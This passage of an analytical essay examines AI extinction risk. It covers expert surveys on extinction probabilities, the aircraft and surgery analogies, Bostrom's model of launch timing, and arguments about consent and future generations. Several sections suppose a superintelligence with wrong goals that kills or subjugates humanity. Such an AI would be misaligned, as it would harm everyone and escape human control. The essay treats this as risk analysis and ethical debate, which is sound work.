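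Grace replies that the invitations did not mention risk, and that her team paid people to take part. She also found that respondents to the 2023 survey who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace believes that such refusals are rare, and notes that 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end.

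Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace accepts that, because her questions combine extinction with "disempowerment", nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 10% is for the death of everyone. She sees some evidence that the share is low. The crash in the aircraft story kills everyone on board, which is worse than some of the outcomes respondents may have had in mind.

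### What newer surveys have found

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The essay's claim about half of researchers therefore has much better support now than when the essay appeared. However, only 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents the leading AI companies, whose researchers now publish less.

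Those researchers are the closest equivalent to the engineers who built the aircraft. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of three leading companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the risk at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The organisation that filmed them acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, so the interviews do not show what most employees think.

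A figure of 10% can also refer to something much less severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

Researchers who give alarming probabilities of extinction do not always seem worried about it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers in 2024 to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misuse, which she sees every day, so this result is consistent with the other survey. But it suggests that the probability someone gives when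 asked is a poor guide to what she thinks is important.

In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents favoured slower progress, 29% the current pace and 34% faster progress. If the people who answered this question were typical of the whole sample, at least one respondent in six saw a 10% risk or more and still did not favour slowing down. An engineer who expected her aircraft to crash one time in ten would be unlikely to want it to take off sooner. These researchers may expect great benefits from AI, doubt that slowing down would make it safer, or not fully believe their own figures. Opinion may also have changed since the survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys asked different questions, which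 may explain the difference.

### Crash rates and guesses

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the comparison with aircraft engineers "wildly misleading" in a thread the day after the essay appeared (Giansiracusa, 2023). He pointed out that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and plenty of data, whereas nothing comparable supports the AI figures. He also thought that AI experts benefit from making their work look powerful, while airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous. Sundin added that the aircraft does not exist yet, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet.

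The surveys themselves give reasons for caution. In the latest one, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked a similar question, when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. AI Impacts also mentions an experiment by other researchers in which people first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this would happen with AI researchers, since those who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. Even so, survey estimates can depend on how a question is worded, whereas an airliner's crash rate does not.

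The third premise is therefore false as it stands, but the argument may not need it. The 10% in the story cannot be an ordinary crash rate, because no airline could stay in business if one flight in ten crashed. So readers assume that the engineers have found something wrong with this particular aircraft.

Suppose instead that the aircraft is the first of its kind and has never flown. Half the engineers put the risk of a crash at 10% because they don't understand how it will behave in the air. Most passengers would still refuse to board, even though that figure is little more than a guess. The true risk might be 1% or 40%, and that uncertainty is no reason to feel safe. Giansiracusa's objection is a good reason not to quote 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

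If we reasoned this way about every danger that someone imagines, nobody would ever fly. The engineers' warning deserves attention if they can say what might go wrong and why. Grace is similarly modest about her survey, which refutes the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried. She thinks this is a reason to investigate the danger urgently, not to act on the exact numbers.

### What "half say at least 10%" leaves open

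Even if we trust the experts completely, we can't work out their average estimate from the essay's statistic. Suppose ten engineers inspect an aircraft, and exactly five of them put the risk of a crash at 10% or more.

| Five engineers say | The other five say | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 2% | 31% |
| 100% | 9% | 54.5% |

All four groups fit the description, and their averages range from 5% to almost 55%. In the 2022 survey, the average answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes was 14% and the median was 5%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the average, while a quarter answered 0%.

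Averaging the engineers' estimates does not give the true risk either. If five engineers examined the wing and found a crack, while the other five only checked the seats, the passenger should listen to the first five and ignore the average. If all ten relied on the same faulty instrument, they could all be wrong for the same reason. To learn more from experts' disagreement, we need to know what each expert examined, which a list of percentages does not include.

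The choice of statistic can also change the impression a survey gives. Sundin notes that 9% of respondents to the question about extremely bad outcomes gave them a probability of at least 50%, but 20% gave at least 50% to an "extremely good" outcome. An enthusiast could have used the same survey to ask whether you would board an aircraft if one in five engineers thought it had at least a 50% chance of taking you somewhere extremely good.

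### Passengers who cannot stay at the gate

A passenger who refuses to board loses a ticket and perhaps a holiday. If dying in a crash has a value of 0 and arriving safely has a value of 1, a 10% chance of a crash gives boarding an expected value of 0.9. Boarding is then the better choice only if staying behind is worth less than 0.9. Missing a holiday takes away far less than a tenth of the value of the rest of your life, so almost everyone should stay at the gate.

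But suppose the passengers are in a besieged city where one resident in four will die before help arrives. Staying then has a value of at most 0.75, so they should board even if they fully believe the engineers. People who expect advanced AI to prevent wars or pandemics are in effect saying humanity is in a similar position. They may be right, but they need evidence about the danger of staying, just as their opponents need evidence about the danger of flying.

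The choice is also different with AI because nobody can stay behind. Holt can refuse to board an aircraft, but an AI system that kills everyone would kill him whatever he decided. His answer to Raskin is good evidence about how he would protect himself, but society has to decide whether the aircraft should take off with everyone on it, including people who have not consented. And because developers are in a race, if one company refuses to build the system, another may build it instead.

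The passenger has only two options, but humanity may have a third: keeping the aircraft on the ground while the engineers inspect it. The essay recommends something close to this. A delay is worthwhile only if it makes the flight safer, which depends on whether the engineers know what to look for and whether anyone else takes off in the meantime.

Russian roulette is a less suitable analogy for this choice. A player who refuses loses nothing, and one who survives is no better off, so the comparison leaves out AI's possible benefits. It also assumes a real risk of death, whereas Yann LeCun, for example, thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero.

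Russian roulette illustrates how repeated risks add up. A player who spins the cylinder before every shot has a chance of (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, of surviving four turns. As with Bostrom's urn, this calculation applies to AI only if the risk is the same each time.

### Airline safety as a standard for AI

In January 2026, the psychologist Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland used commercial aviation as a safety standard for AI. He reported a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), he says that, by experts' estimates, the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from commercial aviation, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day.

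Noetel gives some of the numbers behind this claim. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or about 330 people in each of five aircraft a day. He also says that expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, but does not explain how he converts these percentages into a number of deaths.

We can come close to his figure with two further assumptions. Suppose that 0.38 percentage points of the 2% are for human extinction, which is the forecast by 89 forecasters and experts that The Irish Times reported, and that any lesser catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. With eight billion people alive, the calculation is:

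- Extinction: 0.38% of 8 billion is about 30 million expected deaths.
- Lesser catastrophes: 1.62% of 800 million is about 13 million.
- Together, that is about 43 million deaths over 75 years, or roughly 580,000 a year.
- Dividing by 150 gives a risk about 3,900 times that of aviation.

The 600,000 deaths a year are expected deaths, not actual ones, and if these forecasts are right, the most likely outcome is that no such catastrophe happens this century. "Five Dreamliners a day" spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster evenly over 75 years, which makes it look like a steady, countable loss of life. About 70% of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% estimate for extinction, which is the least testable number in the calculation. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the total stayed at 2%, the result would fall from about 3,900 to about 1,700.

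The comparison also depends on the choice of aviation, which is exceptionally safe. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the same 600,000 expected deaths could be described as half the danger of road traffic. That sounds much less shocking, although extinction, unlike road accidents, would also end humanity's future.

The 94% figure may not reflect views about extinction, because someone thinking of driverless cars or medical software could reasonably want them to be as safe as an airliner. Noetel's other results are more relevant here. Eighty percent of respondents would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in return for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. The delay question assumes that a delay would reduce the risk, but both results suggest that many people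 would give up large benefits for safety.

### Who has to show what

A manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and the passengers do not have to prove that it will crash. Harari and his co-authors make the same point about drug companies, which must test a medicine before they sell it. This part of the argument holds despite the objections to the survey, because it requires only that informed people have given reasons to take the risk of a disaster seriously, and that the disaster would kill people who had no say in the decision.

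Someone can insist that AI companies explain why their systems will be safe without believing that the chance of extinction is 10%, or any other number. A company that responds by criticising the survey gives a reason to distrust the 10% figure, but doesn't show that its own system is safe.

How much reassurance people should require depends on what they lose by waiting. Holidaymakers can insist on a full inspection of the aircraft, while people trying to leave a besieged city may reasonably settle for a quick look at the engines. So those who want to delay AI also need to explain what would be lost by waiting and what the engineers would do with the time.

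## The patient facing risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that everyone now alive is in danger whether or not we build superintelligence. On this view, we are like people in a besieged city, who are in danger even if they don't board the aircraft, rather than holidaymakers, who can stay at the gate. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and asks us to imagine a patient with severe heart disease.

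Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation makes him much more likely to die that day, but if he survives he gains many years in better health. He can also postpone it in the hope of finding a more skilful surgeon, though he may die while he waits.

The disease stands for ageing, illness and everything else that now kills people, about 170,000 a day. The operation stands for launching a superintelligent system, and waiting for a better surgeon stands for delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. Death on the operating table stands for AI killing everyone. Recovery stands for a very long and healthy life, because Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would find cures for disease and ageing if it did what people want.

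Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Both sentences might be true, but the first means that everyone dies at once and nobody comes after them, while the second means that people die one by one, as they always have, and new generations follow. If the heart patient dies in surgery, his children live on, but a failed AI launch would kill them too.

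Bostrom deliberately leaves out most of this difference. He takes a person-affecting view, without claiming that it is correct, and sets the interests of future generations aside for later work. He asks what would be best for the people now alive, on fairly ordinary assumptions about what they want.

### When a launch lengthens life

Suppose a person has the same chance of dying every year. If that chance is *m*, she can expect to live another 1/*m* years, so a yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives her 40 more years. Let m₀ be yearly mortality without superintelligence and m₁ mortality after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone immediately, the two options have these values:

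- Never launching: q₀/m₀
- Launching now: (1 − x) × q₁/m₁

Launching is better for life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if the second value is larger. Rearranging gives the rule:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He sets the death rate after a launch at about 7 in 10,000 a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant rate, a person could expect to live another 1,400 years. He also tries a gain of only 20 years.

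| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Each percentage is the highest risk of universal death at which a launch still raises life expectancy. For example, 1 − 40/1,400 is about 97%, and 1 − 40/60 is about 33%.

The 97% limit assumes that every launch that kills nobody delivers the long lives. If such a launch instead has only a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing, survivors can expect 176 years on average, and the limit falls to 77%. That is still very high, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 years on average, far more than the 40 years people can expect without a launch.

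In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against using this rule to call a 97% risk "acceptable." The rule identifies only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and people may reasonably care about other things.

### How long to wait

A patient who decides to have surgery still has to decide when. Bostrom assumes that the risk from a launch starts at p₀ and that safety research reduces it by a fixed proportion each year. If people launch after *t* years, their expected remaining years of life are:

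E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the years they gain if it does. The letter *r* measures how fast the risk falls, and is about 0.105 if research removes 10% of it each year. The best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

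If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the number is about 1.07 and the best delay is eight months. The table gives the best delay for other cases.

| Starting risk | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
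| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

When safety research is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and when it is very fast, they don't need to wait long. The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

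The results change a good deal if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch then falls from 97% to 44%. But discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better, because impatient people have a reason to want that life sooner.

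People may also value additional years less the more years they already expect. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom represents this preference with a curve from health economics, in which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would accept up to a 40% risk of death to double her remaining years, compared with 50% if she considered only the average number of years she would live. For a chance at 1,400 years, the limit falls only from 97% to 93%, because the gain is so large.

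Even in the more cautious versions, the best choice can be to launch at a frightening level of risk. One version combines the 3% discount rate, this curve and a life twice as good after the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's most detailed models assume that researchers will learn fastest once the system is finished. In one model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is ready, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it is often better to build the system sooner, so that the rapid progress can begin, and a pause is most useful between building the system and releasing it.

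The rapid progress is an assumption, though a plausible one, since engineers learn things from a finished machine that they cannot learn from a design. The advice also works only if someone can carry out the late pause. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead, which leaves it little time to pause on its own. If the race makes a late pause impossible, hurrying could take away years that people would otherwise have had for safety work.

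He is equally doubtful about pauses that governments impose. They might come too early, drive the work to less careful countries, or become permanent. For these reasons he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### One operation for eight billion patients

The average person in Bostrom's calculation has 40 years left, but most people have more or fewer. Suppose a successful launch gives everyone 20 extra years of the same quality. A young woman with 55 years left should accept a risk of up to 1 − 55/75, or about 27%. Her grandfather, with 8 years left, should accept up to 1 − 8/28, or about 71%. At a risk of 50%, his expected remaining life rises from 8 years to 14, while hers falls from 55 to 37.5.

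If each of them could have a separate operation, he would choose surgery and she would refuse. But there is only one launch, which will kill either both of them or neither.

With a gain of 1,400 years, their limits are close, at about 99% for the grandfather and 96% for the granddaughter, but they still disagree about timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula the grandfather should launch now and the granddaughter should wait 12 years. The grandfather's yearly risk of death is 1 in 8, so he has only a 22% chance of living another 12 years.

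Bostrom acknowledges that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier AI launch than people who are safe and comfortable. If we give extra weight to gains for the worst-off, as many moral theories do, the best launch date for society is earlier. He adds that poor people can generally expect to die sooner than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

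One view about ageing would support the young instead. It compares a life to a cup that is full at about seventy, so that further years add little. On this view the old have already had what matters, while the young could still miss out on it. Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to us mainly because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

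That is a reasonable defence of the value of an old person's life, but giving more weight to an old man's gains does not answer the objection about the separateness of persons. We normally help a sick man by treating him, whereas here we would be helping him by exposing his granddaughter to a danger she has good reason to refuse.

The 97% limit depends on a political assumption about who will receive the treatment, as well as a medical one. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got the long lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be roughly 0.001%.

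Another commenter noticed that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second proposal monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He also pointed out that the certain killings would make the lives of survivors and victims very unequal. Both replies seem right, but they rely on moral considerations that a life-expectancy calculation leaves out.

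### Counting the people who come later

Restricting the calculation to living people has a larger effect than any of the medical assumptions. As an illustration, suppose that all future generations together are worth ten times the 1,400 years of the living, and that they will exist on either path unless AI kills everyone:

- Never launching: 40 + 14,000 = 14,040
- Launching now: (1 − x) × (1,400 + 14,000) = (1 − x) × 15,400

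The limit is now 1 − 14,040/15,400, or about 9%, instead of 97%. If future generations are worth a hundred times the 1,400 years, the limit falls to about 1%.

The illustration assumes that humanity would be safe without superintelligence. If there were instead a 20% chance that a pandemic or nuclear war would end the human future without it, the 9% limit would rise to about 27%. Someone who cares about posterity may therefore still accept a fairly high risk from AI, but she needs evidence that other dangers are serious and that AI would reduce them, which daily deaths from old age do not provide.

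A little concern for future generations can delay the best launch date by years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the paper's timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

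Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, objected that the choice of moral view "trivially overdetermines the answer". If we assume that only living people matter and that only AI can make them immortal, it follows almost immediately that they should gamble a great deal on AI. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have staked everything on a faint hope of immortality, and we would not be here.

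Bostrom replied that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that his earlier papers did the same for the view that counts all possible future people. In one of them, from 2003, he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some weight alongside others, like one party in a parliament. He also said that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in later ages.

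Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but denied that they are indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy. The surveys by Schubert and colleagues partly support both sides, since most people thought extinction would be bad, but not mainly because of the lost future.

Calling the person-affecting view selfish is unfair, because someone can devote her life to strangers and still see no duty to create more people. Habryka's complaint about presentation is harder to answer. Bostrom writes in his abstract, without qualification, that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, and he mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. A reader who remembers the analogy but forgets that it is restricted to that view will take away a conclusion the paper does not argue for.

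### What patients want besides more years

A good surgeon asks what the patient hopes to do with his life before recommending an operation. Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out such answers. He wrote that people want their children to be happy, and that they want the world not to end, or want to live in one they understand. He thought the surgery analogy replaced the patient with a planner who decides for him.

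Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He had already considered love for relatives, and thought its effects might roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents'. He thought AI might help people understand the world, most of which is already a mystery to them. He said the wish that humanity should continue belonged to the separate analysis he had put off.

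Putting it off is awkward even on a person-affecting view. If a living woman wants humanity to outlast her, extinction frustrates that wish, and we can count this without giving any weight to people who do not yet exist. Scheffler's infertility scenario suggests that such wishes may matter a great deal to people. So a person-affecting view that counts what people want, as well as how long and how well they live, could recommend much more caution than Bostrom's models do.

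Many survey respondents also reject risks far below Bostrom's limits. His rule allows a 33% risk of death in return for 20 extra years of life, but half of the Australians in Noetel's survey rejected even a 1% risk in return for those years and a solution to climate change. Bostrom could reply that people answer such questions badly, but he would then be overruling the patient's own decision.

### Who may sign the consent form

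*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge begins to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would surely refuse.

Jumping the canal saves only five minutes, a trivial benefit, so the story by itself doesn't count against an operation that might save a life. If one of your relatives were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, you might tell the driver to jump. But he would still have no right to try it without asking.

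Consent is central to *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

Bostrom had answered a similar point from Kulveit. He said that the heart patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that we can study how a launch would affect people's interests regardless of who ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the calculation doesn't give anyone the right to act on it, just as a cardiologist's risk estimates don't give her the right to operate.

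A majority vote is also not quite the same as consent. Nine patients on a ward cannot agree to surgery on behalf of the tenth. Majorities do decide on some risks that individuals cannot escape, such as where to build a dam, but usually within limits that protect the minority. Even a large majority in favour of a launch would not settle whether those limits allow a risk of death for everyone.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who object to imposing any risk of death on others are inconsistent, because we risk running someone over on the way to work or giving a stranger flu without asking permission. This is a good reply to the claim that all such risks require individual consent. But an ordinary drive to work has less than a one in a million chance of killing anybody, and drivers share the roads under laws that legislatures can change. A 10% chance of killing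 everyone is a very different imposition, so we need to explain which risks require consent.

The grandfather might object that he never agreed to wait either. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued over whether delaying a cure harms the people who die without it. One said that a delay withholds a benefit, whereas a factory that releases a carcinogen does harm. On this view, a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has not injured her would-be patients. Another replied that a man who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a law against AI development is more like the gunman's threat than the scientist's retirement.

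The gunman comparison works best if the surgeon endangers only her patient. If her operation had a 10% chance of blowing up the hospital, the police might be right to stop her, even though the patient would die. A fair decision would still have to take his lost chance of a cure into account.

### Worse outcomes and other cures

In the surgery story, the worst outcome is death. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that AI might bring something worse, such as permanent servitude for everyone but a few powerful people who had gained complete control of it. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the successful ones would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to about 49%. Tyranny and slavery have been common in history, though another reader counted such outcomes among the exotic possibilities that Bostrom had set aside.

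On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive. Since his *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, the chance of building such a system could be higher than *x*. Whether this makes a launch more attractive depends on what life would be like for the survivors.

The patient might also recover without the operation. If ordinary medicine learned to slow ageing, it could make sense to wait much longer for AI to become safe. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, raising people's average remaining life from 40 years to 200 would lengthen the best delay from eight months to between 15 and 16 years. Bostrom accepts the general point and models a sudden fall in mortality but, as a commenter complained, he does not estimate how likely one is. Without that estimate, we cannot tell how much weight to give the delays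 he calculates for a world without better medicine.

Another commenter suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that doctors can later revive them. If a small chance of a very long life justifies gambling with everyone's survival, it would seem to justify freezing oneself first, which endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in the medicine of ageing would be a reason to delay AI. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, that research on ageing has been slow, and that civilisation might collapse in the meantime.

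### How cautious to be on everyone's behalf

A surgeon can ask her patient how much risk he is willing to take, but someone calculating the best policy for humanity has to choose a single attitude to risk for everyone. The result can depend almost entirely on that choice.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth, but only by accepting a constant yearly risk of extinction, and who must choose when to stop. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk. If people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, a 1% risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, so another year of AI is worth it. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption,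 because the loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, she should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. Both assumptions are common in economics. If a population contains people of both kinds, no single stopping date is best for everyone, and a compromise date would suit neither group.

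According to Bostrom, Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality as well as making them richer. This fits the surgery story, because another decade of life is valuable even to a rich man who may have little use for another car. The declining value of consumption is therefore a weaker reason for him to refuse the risk.

In Jones's model, greater caution means taking less risk of extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reached a more disturbing result in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024). His argument concerns people who want to do the most good over the very long run and accept that the future could be terrible as well as wonderful. He replaces expected utility with the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

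In a simplified example, extinction has a value of 0, a good future 100 and a terrible one −100, and humanity has a 70% chance of the good future if it survives. The expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, so survival is better than extinction. A cautious person might start from the worst outcome and count a 70% chance of improving on it as only 0.7², or 49%. For her, survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is slightly worse than extinction.

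The conclusion depends on the probability of a terrible future, which nobody knows, and on how cautious the rule is. If the chance of a good future is 80%, the same chooser gives survival a value of 28 and prefers it. Some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject the rule, at least for decisions on behalf of everyone. A person may fear great suffering so much that she would refuse a life likely to be good, but that does not entitle her to refuse it for other people.

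Jones and Pettigrew both start from a cautious chooser, but extinction is the worst possible outcome in Jones's model, while Pettigrew allows for a worse one. We therefore can't apply the advice that humanity should be as careful as a sensible patient until we know which outcome the patient most wants to avoid, and billions of patients may give different answers.

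## Humanity as an adolescent, and societies that bind themselves

Bostrom's heart patient is an adult who can listen to his doctor and decide for himself. Other writers compare humanity to a teenager whose powers have outgrown her judgement, but they draw different conclusions from the comparison.

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote about "technological adolescence" in *Smithsonian* magazine in 1978, according to Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations*. He was arguing for listening for radio messages from other civilisations. A single message, he wrote in *Cosmic Search*, would show that a civilisation can survive this stage. He did not think the comparison with adolescence showed this by itself. In *Who Speaks for Earth?*, the last episode of his television series *Cosmos*, he wondered whether we see no obvious signs of other civilisations because they rush to destroy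 themselves. *Our Technological Adolescence* quotes a commentary he added ten years later, in which he called the present a "difficult passage" that could lead to destruction or to the stars.

A message from space would show that civilisations can survive, but not how commonly they do, because those that had destroyed themselves would send nothing. We would learn little from silence either. Sagan and his colleagues estimated that our galaxy has about a million technical civilisations, or only about one for every 250,000 stars, so astronomers could search for a very long time without finding one.

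In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. He puts the existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks a risk this large cannot last. At that rate, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and a 1% chance of surviving 25, so either people will reduce the risk or it will destroy them. Ord expects people to reduce it, because the greatest risks come from human actions, which people can change.

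William MacAskill, also a philosopher, focuses more on how much of the teenager's life is still to come. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), he and Hilary Greaves point out that when a teenager decides what to study, the effect on the rest of her life matters more than how much she will enjoy the subject in the short term. They use the comparison to introduce strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

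Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrowed Sagan's phrase in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay opens with a scene from *Contact*, the film based on Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived this stage. Amodei believes AI is about to give humanity "almost unimaginable power" and that nobody knows whether our institutions are mature enough to use it. He calls the coming years an inevitable "rite of passage", and thinks the odds of getting through are good if people act decisively and carefully.

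### Working out humanity's age

Mammal species typically last about a million years, and Ord puts the age of ours at about 200,000, a fifth of that span. A fifth of an 80-year human life is 16 years, so humanity is the equivalent of a 16-year-old. Ord says this makes it just old enough to get itself into serious trouble.

Other reasonable figures give very different ages:

| Time so far | Total lifespan | Age in a life of 80 years |
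|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 million years | 16 years |
| 300,000 years | 1 million years | 24 years |
| 200,000 years | 2 million years | 8 years |
| 200,000 years | 1 billion years | 6 days |
| 0.5% of all the years people will ever live | – | 5 months |

The figure of 300,000 years comes from MacAskill's summary of his book in Next Big Idea Club's *What We Owe the Future*. *Homo erectus*, a close relative of ours, lasted almost two million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion. The last row uses a thought experiment from MacAskill's *The Case for Longtermism*, in which you imagine living every human life in turn. Even if humanity lasts only a million years and its population falls to a tenth of today's, 99.5% of that combined life is still to come. The share already lived is so small because very few people were alive during most of the past. MacAskill also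 told RNZ, in *What we owe to future generations* (2022), that humanity is in its adolescence, although this count puts it in infancy.

Ord offers his calculation as an illustration, and adds that humanity is not a typical species because it can both destroy itself and protect itself from dangers that wiped out other species.

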